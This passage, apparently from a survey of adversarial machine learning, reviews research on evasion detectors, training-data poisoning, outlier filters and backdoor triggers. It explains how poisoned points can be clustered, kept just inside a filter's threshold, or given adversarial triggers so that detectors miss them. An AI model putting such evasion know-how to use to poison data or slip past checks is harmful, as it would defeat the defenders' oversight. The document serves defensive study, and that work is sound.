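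Results for certified defences, which don't depend on the choice of attack, fit that factor closely. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr considered was provably correct on 39% of images at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the best certified detector on 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### What published detectors had implicitly claimed

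Tramèr then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For most of them, he had to calculate the robust accuracy by subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, had 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% ordinary errors at an L2 budget of 4, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%.

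Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier better than the best one known, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. The table includes some detectors discussed earlier, and its classifiers date from about 2021 or before.

| Detector | Data and budget ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
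| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Two opposing tests | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Comparison of scores with and without noise | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Tramèr explains this mainly by noting that most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks. Others had tried adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. In one case, the perturbation budget was larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can usually turn a 4 into an actual 9, which no detector should be able to flag.

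The count of twelve includes very different cases. The two opposing tests exceeded the best classifier by two points, too small a margin to call a breakthrough, while some other detectors exceeded it by more than 40. A detector that passes the check can still be insecure. The noise-comparison detector in the last row is one of the two that passed, but the attack by Tramèr and colleagues that matched its scores evaded it completely.

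Classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to make the highest claims plausible. Bunzel (2026, *VanillaBench*) surveyed the models on the RobustBench leaderboard, the newest of them from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labelled 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 93.6% of clean images. One of the 14 detectors implied a robust accuracy of 81% at 10/255. Another implied 96% at 2/255, which is higher than the clean accuracy of any of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel listed for a budget of 8/255.

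The check deserves less weight if unlimited computing time would make robust classification much easier, because an impractically slow classifier that beats the record would then be no surprise. Tramèr thought unlimited time probably would not help much. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images and still fail on new ones, which suggests that they lack data more than computing power.

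Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, constructed tasks in which a defender who computes more after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model published in advance. These tasks are artificial, with many valid answers per input, and the proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, so we can infer little about photographs from this result. For classification, they proved that every learnable task has either a defence or an attack that fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's computing resources. Such defenders flag the attack's inputs about as often as natural ones. The theorem does not determine which a given task has, the defence or the attack.

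### A detector trained against its own attackers

Detector designers now sometimes build the adaptive attack into training. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) kept an image classifier fixed and trained a copy of it as a "verifier". During training, they repeatedly used PGD to search for images that both the classifier and the verifier got wrong, then trained the verifier on the images' original labels. In use, the detector rejects an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's chosen class.

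This detector and four others were each tested against an attack designed for it, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of about 5%. On CIFAR-10, 57% of the successful attacks passed the verifier, compared with 98% to 100% for the other four detectors. Without the adversarial part of the training, 99.8% passed the verifier.

The other detectors had AUCs between 0.006 and 0.03. An AUC that far below 0.5 means nearly every attacked image scored as less suspicious than nearly every clean one. A defender could respond by flagging unusually low scores, but the attacker could then aim for an ordinary score, as Tramèr and colleagues did against the noise-comparison detector.

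An attack with an L2 budget of 3 was much more successful against the verifier, passing 96% of the time on CIFAR-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a failure to generalise from one norm to another, but the size of the changes may explain much of it. On a 32 × 32 colour image, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74, so the L2 attack could make considerably larger changes than the verifier saw in training. On STL-10, where images are normally 96 × 96 pixels, the same L∞ budget allows an L2 change of up to 5.2, which makes an L2 budget of 3 the tighter limit. Only 38% of the L2 attacks passed on that dataset, compared with 51% for PGD.

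Tramèr's method of subtraction gives the verifier and its classifier a combined robust accuracy of at least 30% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is believable because it implies only a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255. It is also well below the 75.28% that the best adversarially trained classifier achieves at 8/255 without a detector.

### Do robust models make attacks easier to detect?

Frederickson and colleagues, whose experiments were on poisoned training data, proposed that robust models should also help with detection. If a model resists small changes, an attacker has to make large ones, which are easier to notice.

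Tramèr's reverse theorem makes the same idea precise. A classifier with 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 would give a detector with the same robust accuracy at 16/255. But the detector may reject or mislabel nearly a quarter of clean images, and it would still need the impractical search.

Adversarial training forces attackers to make larger changes. AutoAttack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier every time with changes of up to 4/255. Against the most robust model, it fails on three quarters of all test images even at 8/255, where people often notice the change. But the model classifies about 18% of images correctly when they are clean and incorrectly after a change of 8/255 or less. An attacker who can choose which image to alter may therefore need only a slightly larger change than against an ordinary classifier.

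The most direct evidence on detection comes from systems that combine a detector with an adversarially trained classifier. Yun and colleagues repeated their adaptive attack after replacing the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one. For the strongest of the three attack settings they tried, the table gives the share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images on which the attack failed, either because the classifier was still right or because the detector flagged the image.

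| False positive rate | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.7% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| 25% | 44.5% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 68.5% | 96.3% |

The improvement is very large, but these figures don't separate the detector's contribution from the classifier's own resistance. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey would score about 80% on this measure without a detector. The flat right-hand column also suggests that the threshold hardly matters there, so most of the robustness may come from the classifier. Tramèr's check gives no reason to reject the 93.3% figure. If the classifier had 87% clean accuracy, about average for Bunzel's models, the system's robust accuracy would be at least 76%, in line with the 79% that a classifier had already reached at half the budget in 2021.

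Zhang and colleagues' results are easier to interpret because adversarial training cut their detector's false alarms by about two thirds with almost no loss of detection. The gain came from clean images, not from larger changes by the attacker, so this isn't the mechanism Frederickson and colleagues had in mind, although either would help a defender.

The proposal holds up reasonably well for image classifiers and for the kind of change the model was trained on, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and that its protection does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

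### Measuring a detector fairly

Carlini and Wagner advised designers to test detectors against a strong iterative attack, to show that an attacker with full knowledge of the defense also fails, and to evaluate on datasets besides MNIST. They also asked designers to report the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate and to publish their code, since seven of the ten detectors had no published code.

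The share of attacks a detector stops can depend heavily on the false positive rate the defender accepts. With an ordinary classifier, the combined detector in the table above stops a fifth of attacks at a 5% false positive rate and two thirds at 50%. At a 1% rate, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier caught only 22% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

Testing at a single budget can also mislead, because detectors can rank differently at different budgets. Yun and colleagues compared their combined detector with BEYOND, which uses a large pre-trained network to compare an image with altered copies of itself. They tested both against Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to evade detectors, at a 5% false positive rate. At a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), 88% of attacks failed against BEYOND and 75% against the combined detector. At 8/255, the figures were 14% for BEYOND and 34% for the combined detector.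 Plotting the attacker's success and the detection rate over a range of budgets and thresholds avoids this problem and shows which budget suits the attacker best.

The hardest part of measuring how much a detector hinders an attacker is knowing whether the attack was strong enough. Orthogonal-PGD attacks on Yun and colleagues' detector failed 34% of the time at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but an attack that directly lowered the detector's score failed 21% of the time. That attack had an adjustable weight on evading the detector and did best at the largest of the three weights tried, so a larger weight might have worked even better.

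Robust classifiers have a common test, AutoAttack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it. Under AutoAttack, one classifier's robust accuracy fell from the 32.32% its designers had reported to 0.28%, while that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack on its own does not try to evade a detector, so it can't serve as the common test for detectors. As a sensible compromise, Vashagh and Razavi-Far started from its output and then refined the images against the detector.

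Recent re-tests have had much the same results as the early ones. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) tested a published detector, AmI, on 6,705 CW images and concluded that AmI's high accuracy came from tuning a single parameter. For language models, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes two studies from 2025 in which adaptive attacks defeated published defences, eight in one study and twelve in the other, mostly at high success rates.

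Some defences hold up even when the attacker knows about them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against adversarial patches, which are small, heavily altered areas of a picture. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, but PAD held up. PAD relies on features that a patch must have to work, so a patch that hides them loses much of its effect. On MNIST, by contrast, the attacker could leave the border pixels alone with almost no loss of attack strength.

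## Poisoned training points and outlier filters

The detectors described so far check the inputs to a trained model, but a defender can also filter the training data. The poisoned points that most influence a model tend to lie far from the clean data, where even a simple filter can find them.

### Why the most damaging point is an outlier

LASSO fits a linear model and chooses which features to use. It minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. In *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked LASSO and the related methods ridge regression and the elastic net. Their attack adds a point with a fixed label to the training data. It then repeatedly calculates how a small move of that point would change the trained model's loss and moves the point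 in the direction that raises the loss.

A one-feature example shows where this search leads. Suppose 25 clean points have a feature value of 1 and the label 1, another 25 have a feature value of −1 and the label −1, and the model predicts the label as w times the feature. Least squares gives w = 1, with no error. The attacker adds one point with a positive feature value x and the label −1, which changes the weight to

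w = (50 − x) / (50 + x²)

When the poisoned point is at x = 1, among clean data but with the wrong label, w is still 0.96. It falls to 0.60 at x = 5, 0.27 at x = 10 and 0 at x = 50. With a LASSO penalty of λ = 0.1 (added to half the average squared error), w would reach exactly zero a little earlier, at about x = 45, and LASSO would drop the only useful feature. The weight falls because errors are squared. If w stayed at 1, the poisoned point at x = 10 would have a squared error of 121, while a model that ignored the feature would have a total squared error of only 51 over all the points.

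Nothing in this objective keeps the point near the clean data, so it usually stops only at the border of the region the attacker has allowed. Frederickson and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments on two-dimensional data, and the point ended on the border. They objected that the border was arbitrary. A pixel has a minimum and maximum value, but the number of times a word appears in an email has no effective upper limit. Moving the border from well inside the clean data to far outside it lets the point do much more harm but also makes it obvious.

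Poisoned points can do a lot of harm if nobody removes them. When Xiao and colleagues poisoned up to 20% of the training data, LASSO's classification error rose from 2% to 20%. Its choice of features became almost random much sooner, after only a few poisoned samples. Ridge regression was less affected because it spreads the weight over more features, which reduces each training point's influence.

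### A penalty for standing out

Frederickson and colleagues changed the attacker's objective so that an attack point loses value as it becomes more conspicuous:

maximise W(x) − φ · Λ(x)

W is the damage, Λ is an outlier penalty, and φ is the penalty's weight. Ideally, Λ would match the defender's filter. An attacker who doesn't know the filter has to choose a substitute, and the paper proposes two.

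The distance-threshold penalty is zero while the attack point is within a distance d_att of its nearest neighbour in the data, and infinite beyond that. It leaves the original attack unchanged within this range and prevents the point from moving further. The threshold d_att therefore serves the same purpose as φ, but the boundary now depends on where the data points are.

The nearest-neighbour penalty is the distance to the k-th nearest clean point, raised to a power P, and it grows smoothly. In the one-feature example, the nearest clean points are at x = 1, so with P = 2 the penalty is (x − 1)². The table shows the best position for the attack point and the model's mean squared error on the clean data at several values of φ.

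| φ | Best position x | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | about 15 | 0.77 |
| 0.005 | about 8 | 0.43 |
| 0.02 | about 1.15 | 0.002 |

A model that ignores the feature has an error of 1, so the unpenalised attack makes the model useless, while the most cautious one has almost no effect. This penalty works less well on real data. The k-th neighbour changes abruptly as the attack point moves, and the search often gets stuck, so Frederickson and colleagues used only the distance threshold in their experiments.

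### Four experiments

Three of the experiments used public datasets: emails described by word and character frequencies, credit applications, and the votes of 435 members of the US House of Representatives in 1984. The researchers scored every point with four outlier detectors. One measures the distance to the nearest known point. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around legitimate data. An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly and gives a high score to points it can separate from the rest in a few splits. The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours.

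In the first experiment, two attack points made with the original method were mixed with 40 clean ones. Three of the four detectors gave the attack points the highest outlier scores on every dataset. With any of those three, discarding the two highest-scoring points would have stopped the attack without losing any clean data.

The second experiment repeated this with d_att = 1. In nearly every case the attack points no longer had the highest scores, and most scored much lower. They also escaped the other three detectors, even though the attacker had planned only for the distance detector.

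The third experiment measured how much an attack lowered accuracy on artificial data with two classes. Each training set had 50 clean points and one attack point, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Without a filter, the single attack point lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. The researchers then added a filter that discarded any point farther than d_def from its nearest neighbour, and varied the attacker's limit on this distance from 0 to 10. The lowest accuracy was 94.1% with d_def = 1, 94.2% with d_def = 3 and 93.9% with d_def = 5.

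The filter accepts the poisoned point, which has its full effect, until the attacker's distance limit (d_att) exceeds the defender's. The filter then removes the point, and accuracy returns to normal. The best attack therefore stays just inside the filter's threshold. An attacker who is unsure of the threshold should guess low, because staying within a distance of 1 did about as much damage as going out to 5, whereas exceeding the threshold eliminates the damage.

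The fourth experiment used the public datasets again. Outlier scores generally rose as d_att increased from 0 to 10, which Frederickson and colleagues call a clear trade-off between detectability and attack strength. But "strength" here means the distance the attacker allowed, and the paper doesn't report how much harm the attack points did to models trained on these datasets. The evidence that larger distances do more damage comes from the artificial data, with one attack point and one kind of model. The paper also gives no false positive rates for the outlier scores, so the scores show only how the attack points ranked.

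### The price of a strict filter

The three thresholds in the third experiment gave nearly the same accuracy, so the results barely support Frederickson and colleagues' conclusion that the defender was better off with a low one. Most of the benefit came from having any filter, which cut the accuracy loss from 8.3 percentage points to about 2.

A strict filter can also discard honest data that have changed over time, an effect the experiment did not measure. Suppose a feature is normally distributed and the filter discards values more than two standard deviations from the old average. It discards 5% of honest points at first, 16% after the average has drifted by one standard deviation, and 50% after a drift of two. With a limit of three standard deviations, it discards 0.3%, 2% and 16%. The stricter filter would keep a model from learning from new kinds of honest email, for example, as well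 as from the attacker's email.

### Poisoned images from a generative network

Computing the best position for each poisoned point is slow, and for large neural networks it's often impractical. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a network to produce the points instead. An ordinary generative adversarial network has a generator, which makes imitations of real data, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them apart. Their version, pGAN, adds a copy of the classifier under attack. The generator's objective is a weighted sum:

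α · (how well the points fool the discriminator) + (1 − α) · (the classifier's loss)

The weight α plays the same role as φ. At α = 1 the generator only imitates real data, and at α = 0 it ignores concealment. On two overlapping classes of artificial points, the poisoned points matched the class they imitated at α = 1. They moved towards the overlap with the other class as α fell, and at α = 0 they lay far from the genuine points.

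The main test used MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5. The generator made images labelled 5, which replaced genuine 5s in the training data. A filter measured how far each training image lay from its neighbours among 500 trusted images of each digit. Its threshold was set to keep 95% of genuine images. Attacks with α = 0.1 did the most damage, raising the error from 2.5% to over 12% when 40% of the training data was poisoned. Higher values of α had less effect.

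Forty percent is more than researchers typically allow an attacker, a share that Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) put at less than 30% in their survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*. The training set had 500 images of each digit and all the poison went into one class, so 400 of the 500 images labelled 5 were fakes. More training data also weakened the attack. With 20% poison, the gap between the clean and the poisoned classifier shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images.

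A narrower goal needed much less poison. In a test with all ten digits, 4% poison raised the share of 3s that the classifier mistook for 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while overall error rose only slightly. Backdoor attacks are narrower still, because they affect only inputs with a trigger.

The filter caught surprisingly few poisoned images. For α of 0.1 or more, it rejected them less often than genuine ones, because the generator avoids unusual images while real handwriting includes some very odd 5s. Even at α = 0 the rejection rate was not very high, probably because 3s and 5s look so similar that a 3 labelled as a 5 is still close to some genuine 5s. According to the paper, a filter can catch most of the points if the attack is too aggressive. This was true in its artificial example but not on MNIST, where raising α to conceal the attack reduced the damage but did little to reduce detection,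 so an attacker facing this filter had hardly any reason to choose a high α.

### A limit on the damage

Testing one attack after another can't show how bad the next one might be. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated a ceiling on the damage from any attack that passes a given filter. Their attacker adds ε poisoned points for each clean one, so ε = 0.03 means 3 for every 100. The defender discards points outside an allowed region F and trains on the rest. The ceiling is

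min over θ of [ clean loss(θ) + ε · (largest loss(θ; x, y) for any (x, y) in F) ]

The bound holds for any model θ because training picks the model with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so the trained model's total is no higher than θ's. The trained model's loss on the clean part alone can't exceed its total. Under any attack, θ's total is at most its clean loss plus ε times its highest loss on any point the filter lets through. For example, if θ has a clean loss of 0.03 and no point in F has a loss above 0.2, then 30% poison can't push the trained model's clean loss above 0.09. The algorithm searches for the θ with the lowest bound, and the highest-loss points it finds during the search make a strong attack.

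The ceiling is approximate. It assumes that performance on new data matches performance on the clean training data, and that the filter doesn't remove clean points that matter. It also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks trained end to end.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on linear classifiers protected by two outlier filters. The sphere filter discards points too far from the centre of their class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. When the filters used the true class centres, 30% poison raised the error to at most 4% in experiments on two image datasets, MNIST digits 1 and 7 and Dogfish (pictures of dogs and fish). The certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%, respectively. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features,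 most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, so a poisoned review can differ from real ones in many small ways and still be within the allowed distance.

A real defender has to estimate the true centres from data that may already be poisoned. The two image datasets remained safe with up to 5% poison, but at 30% the error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish. The poisoned points had shifted the estimated centres, which rotated the slab and let in points well outside the original region.

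### Points that hide one another

A year later, the same three researchers tested attacks against five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three respectively discarded points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, points that fitted poorly into the main patterns of variation in the data, and points with a high loss under a model trained on all the data.

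Older attacks failed against these filters. The new ones succeeded partly by placing poisoned points close together. A single point far from the rest has distant neighbours, but each point in a tight group of six has five close ones, however far the group is from the clean data. The model also tends to fit a group more closely than a single point, which lowers the loss on the grouped points. Adding poisoned points can therefore make each one harder for these filters to detect, even though poisoning more samples usually makes them easier to detect.

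Koh and colleagues proved that grouping poisoned points need not weaken an attack on two common linear classifiers. If the region the filter accepts is fixed and convex, copies of two distinct points, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could produce.

The sphere and slab filters are harder to fool this way, because a few percent of poison barely moves a class's centre. The attacker instead looks for the most harmful points within the filter's limits. The table shows the test error after 3% poison, under whichever filter did best against the attack. For the ten-digit task, the paper reports results for only the sphere and loss filters.

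| Dataset | Clean error | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 0.7% | little change |
| Dogfish | 1.3% | 8% |
| MNIST, ten digits | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 11.9% | 29% |

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. In both, the digits 1 and 7 were safe at low levels of poison, and IMDB was vulnerable. A filter can therefore limit the damage to almost nothing on one dataset and still allow a lot of damage on another. A defender who has clean data can compute the ceiling on damage before deployment to find out which is the case.

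The loss filter remained the hardest to pass. An earlier attack that sought high-loss points reached only 10% error on Enron against it. Koh and colleagues instead first chose a "decoy", a model that does badly on the test data but fits the clean training data fairly well. They then allowed only poisoned points with a low loss under the decoy. If the attack works, the defender's model ends up close to the decoy, so the poisoned points have a low loss under it too. This raised the error to 24%, but the attack depends on predicting how the defender trains. When the defender used a different loss function or a quicker training method than the attacker expected, the loss filter significantly reduced the damage, while the other four filters did not.

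Stronger regularisation, which limits the influence of any single training point, generally made the damage worse under the sphere filter because the model then fitted the clean data less closely. But it could make the loss filter more effective. These results at most partly support the proposal that more stable models make attacks easier to detect.

These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and they only had to get past automatic filters. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that need not correspond to any grammatical text, so a person reading them might well have noticed the attack.

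Comparing training points with trusted reference data would stop attackers from hiding poisoned points by grouping them together, because those points would no longer count as each other's neighbours. It would not have stopped pGAN, because the filter in all of its experiments was already fitted to trusted images.

### Poisoning the relation between features

An attacker may also want to change what a model learns without making it perform badly. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, attacked image generators by changing how often two features occur together while keeping the frequency of each one the same. They rank poisoning attacks by what a simple detector would have to know about the clean data:

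- A level-0 attack changes the number of samples, so the detector needs only the original count.
- A level-1 attack changes how common a single feature is, so the detector needs the frequency of every feature.
- A level-2 attack changes only how often pairs of features occur together, so the detector needs the joint frequencies of every pair.

Their most extreme example uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Among people without high cheekbones, the attacker replaces some photographs of men with photographs of women, and among people with high cheekbones, the attacker replaces the same number of photographs of women with photographs of men. This affects 58% of the training set.

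| Share of images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women without high cheekbones | 26% | 55% |
| Men without high cheekbones | 29% | 0% |
| Women with high cheekbones | 32% | 3% |
| Men with high cheekbones | 13% | 42% |
| All with high cheekbones | 45% | 45% |
| All men | 42% | 42% |

The last two rows don't change, so a defender who checks one feature at a time finds nothing unusual, but the correlation between the features rises from −0.25 to about 0.94. Anyone who looked at the two features together would notice at once, because a random sample of 20 clean images would almost certainly include a man without high cheekbones.

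Image generators learned the altered relation, though in weaker form. In one generator's images, the correlation between these two features rose from −0.14 to 0.44. For another pair, an open mouth and lipstick, Mohus and colleagues varied the share of the data that the attacker controlled. The effect grew with that share and was statistically significant at 10% and above, but not at 5%. The frequencies of the individual features did not change significantly at any share, so in this test a stronger attack was no easier for a level-1 detector to find.

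The poisoning was less well hidden by the paper's own standard, which counts an attack as stealthy if it causes no significant difference in the quantities a defender might check. One of these was FID, a score that compares generated images with the training images. It differed significantly between clean and poisoned generators in three of the six main comparisons, with the poisoned generator worse in two and better in one. Mohus and colleagues fairly point out that a real defender would have no clean generator to compare with.

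Oddly, the ranking also puts any attack that adds points to a dataset at level 0, the easiest to detect, even if every added point passes all five of Koh and colleagues' filters. Such an attack changes the dataset's size, but a defender who collects data from the public rarely knows how many honest samples to expect, so the count is of little use. The levels describe what information would reveal an attack, and a defender may know a dataset's joint frequencies without knowing its correct size.

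Mohus and colleagues suggest measuring the association between every pair of labelled features, flagging the most extreme pairs and resampling the data until those features are independent. Checking pairs doesn't take much computation. The work grows with the square of the number of features, so 40 features make 780 pairs, but triples and larger groups soon become too numerous to check. They did not test the method, and they point out that many datasets have no labels for the features an attacker might choose. Even with labels, some legitimate associations are stronger than a planted one, and a defender without trusted data has no good way to tell them apart.

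## Backdoors and the number of poisoned samples

A backdoor can need far fewer poisoned samples than an attack that degrades the whole model, so a filter on individual training points has little to find. But the poisoned samples also leave traces in the trained model that a defender can look for. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) varied the number of poisoned images and measured how easy the backdoor was to detect and to remove.

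### How poisoned images plant a trigger

Their simplest attack was BadNets (2017), which stamps a patch on some training images and labels them all as the target class. Their patch was a picture of an apple, covering 3 × 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The stamped images have little else in common, so the patch is the best predictor of their shared label.

A linear model shows why a few poisoned images can be enough. Suppose the target class's score includes a term v·t, where t is 1 if the image has the patch and 0 otherwise. During training, each image changes the weight v in proportion to t times the model's error on that image. Clean images have t = 0, so they don't change v no matter how many there are, and only the poisoned images increase it. Real networks use the same weights for many features, so clean images do interfere somewhat with the attack. But they include no correctly labeled images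 with the patch, which would oppose the attack directly.

Suppose also that the target class normally trails the correct class by 4 points. The trigger then works once v exceeds 4.

### Trigger inversion

A defender who has the model but doesn't know the trigger can search for it. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for the smallest pattern T that makes the model assign almost any image to a given class c:

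minimise the average over images x of loss(x ⊕ T, c) + λ · ‖T‖₁

Here x ⊕ T is the image with the pattern applied, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. The defender repeats the search for every class and suspects a backdoor if one class needs an unusually small pattern. In the linear example, a patch closes the 4-point gap at 80% of its normal strength when v = 5, and at a third of its normal strength when v = 12. A more strongly learned trigger therefore gives a smaller pattern, which is easier to recognise as abnormal.

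Neural Cleanse often fails because even clean models have some patterns, planted by nobody, that push nearly every image into one class. In one search on CIFAR-10, the method produced a pattern that looked like an airplane, which the model correctly classified as an airplane.

Lukas and Kerschbaum's version, Calibrated Trigger Inversion, first makes a repaired copy of the model, then looks for a pattern that makes the original predict class c while the copy still predicts the correct class. An ordinary weakness should affect both models, but a planted trigger should work only on the original. This version outperformed Neural Cleanse at every number of poisoned samples they tested.

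### Effectiveness, detectability and robustness

The paper measures three quantities:

- Effectiveness is the attack success rate when the attacker can poison at most m samples, before any repair.
- Detectability is the AUC of a detector that must tell backdoored models from clean ones. The detector judges whole models, not single images.
- Robustness is the attack success rate that remains after repair, when the defender accepts a loss of at most 2 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. A model counts as repaired if this rate is 5% or less.

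The table gives effectiveness and detectability for BadNets and for a "clean-label" variant, which stamps only images that already belong to the target class.

| Dataset | Attack | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Success rate | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 5 | 0.01% | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 20 | 0.04% | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean-label | 750 | 1.5% | 60% | 0.81 |
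| ImageNet | BadNets | 100 | 0.008% | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 4,000 | 0.3% | 93% | 0.96 |

With five poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked more than two thirds of the time and the detector did little better than guessing. With 20 images, the attack was almost perfect but much easier to detect. Beyond 20 images the detector's AUC hardly rose, and in a separate test with 50 images it was 0.76. On CIFAR-10, then, most of the increase in detectability came while the backdoor was still becoming reliable.

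The clean-label attack leaves no wrong labels in the training data for a person to notice. But it needed 750 images to reach 60% success, and the resulting model was about as detectable as one with a BadNets backdoor that succeeded almost every time.

At the two ImageNet settings in the table, the attack was either ineffective or conspicuous. The figures are rough, because Lukas and Kerschbaum trained only three models per setting and repeated the experiment three times. If each run compared three backdoored models with three clean ones, it had only nine pairs, and one pair in the wrong order would lower that run's AUC by 0.11. An AUC of 0.96 is still clearly high, but 0.57 could easily be chance. They also planted the ImageNet backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained networks, so a model poisoned from the start might behave differently.

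### Why more samples make repair harder

A defender can also try to repair every model without first detecting a backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum's method, which adapts a technique called Pivotal Tuning, retrains the model on a small set of trusted images. It keeps the parameters close to their original values while changing the internal features as much as possible. Training on the trusted images helps preserve the model's ordinary abilities but not the backdoor.

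In the linear example, retraining on clean images alone would not remove the trigger, because those images have t = 0 and leave v unchanged. Adding weight decay, a standard technique that steadily shrinks all weights, does reduce v, while the clean images keep restoring the useful weights. A 20% reduction disables the trigger if v = 5, but if v = 12, v has to shrink by two thirds. This takes longer, and a small set of trusted images can't restore everything the model loses in the meantime.

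The experiments fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, repairing a model lowered its accuracy by about 1 point when its training set had 10 poisoned images and by nearly 2 points when it had 2,000. On ImageNet, a defender with trusted images equal to 1% of the training set could repair two clean-label backdoors but not the one with the most poisoned images.

An attacker who can only poison data therefore has to poison enough samples for the backdoor to survive routine repair, but few enough to avoid attracting attention. Lukas and Kerschbaum found no data-poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and robust to repair. They designed one to be both, which spreads the trigger over several small pieces. It kept a success rate of at least 35% after repair, but was easy to detect.

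The case for the second half of this dilemma is weaker on CIFAR-10. Repair with only 500 trusted images reduced all six published attacks to a success rate of 4% or less, so adding poisoned samples would have had to raise those rates a great deal for the attacks to survive. On ImageNet, reducing every attack to 5% or less required about 31,000 trusted images, or 2.5% of the training set. Each of these results comes from a single run. CLIP, a larger model trained on images and text, was harder to repair, with accuracy losses of up to 8 points, but its backdoors were easier to detect.

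### Triggers that evade detection

The kind of trigger can matter as much as the number of samples. Three of the ImageNet attacks used 500 poisoned images, each repeated 50 times in training. The table shows their results before and after repair, which used trusted images equal to 1% of the training set.

| Trigger | Success before repair | Detection AUC | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
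| Reflections, as in a window | 74% | 1.00 | 3% |
| Slight warping of the image | 20% | 0.63 | 2% |
| Adversarial pattern | 46% | 0.55 | 7% |

The adversarial trigger, a pattern computed to fool a neural network, worked almost half the time, yet the detector could barely distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones. This is probably because the detector searches for patterns that work on the original model but not on a repaired one, and a repaired model also responds to adversarial patterns. Repair still removed most of the backdoor, and simple weight decay reduced its success rate to 1%. The attack therefore avoids the trade-off between strength and detectability, but it would still have to survive repair. An attacker would also have trouble getting a trainer to use the same 500 images 50 times, since many trainers remove duplicates.

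In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data with one trigger and attacked the trained model with others. They chose the later triggers to produce internal features similar to the original's. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned, the original trigger succeeded 99.5% of the time and the new ones 97.1% on average. Finding the trigger in the training data and blocking it would therefore leave many others that work.

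Several detectors failed against this attack. STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, because a strong trigger tends to override the rest of the picture. Its scores for clean and triggered images overlapped heavily. Three other detectors, IBD-PSC, SCALE-UP and Beatrix, were about as accurate as guessing. A method that looks for unusual directions in the features of the training data also did poorly at separating clean images from poisoned ones.

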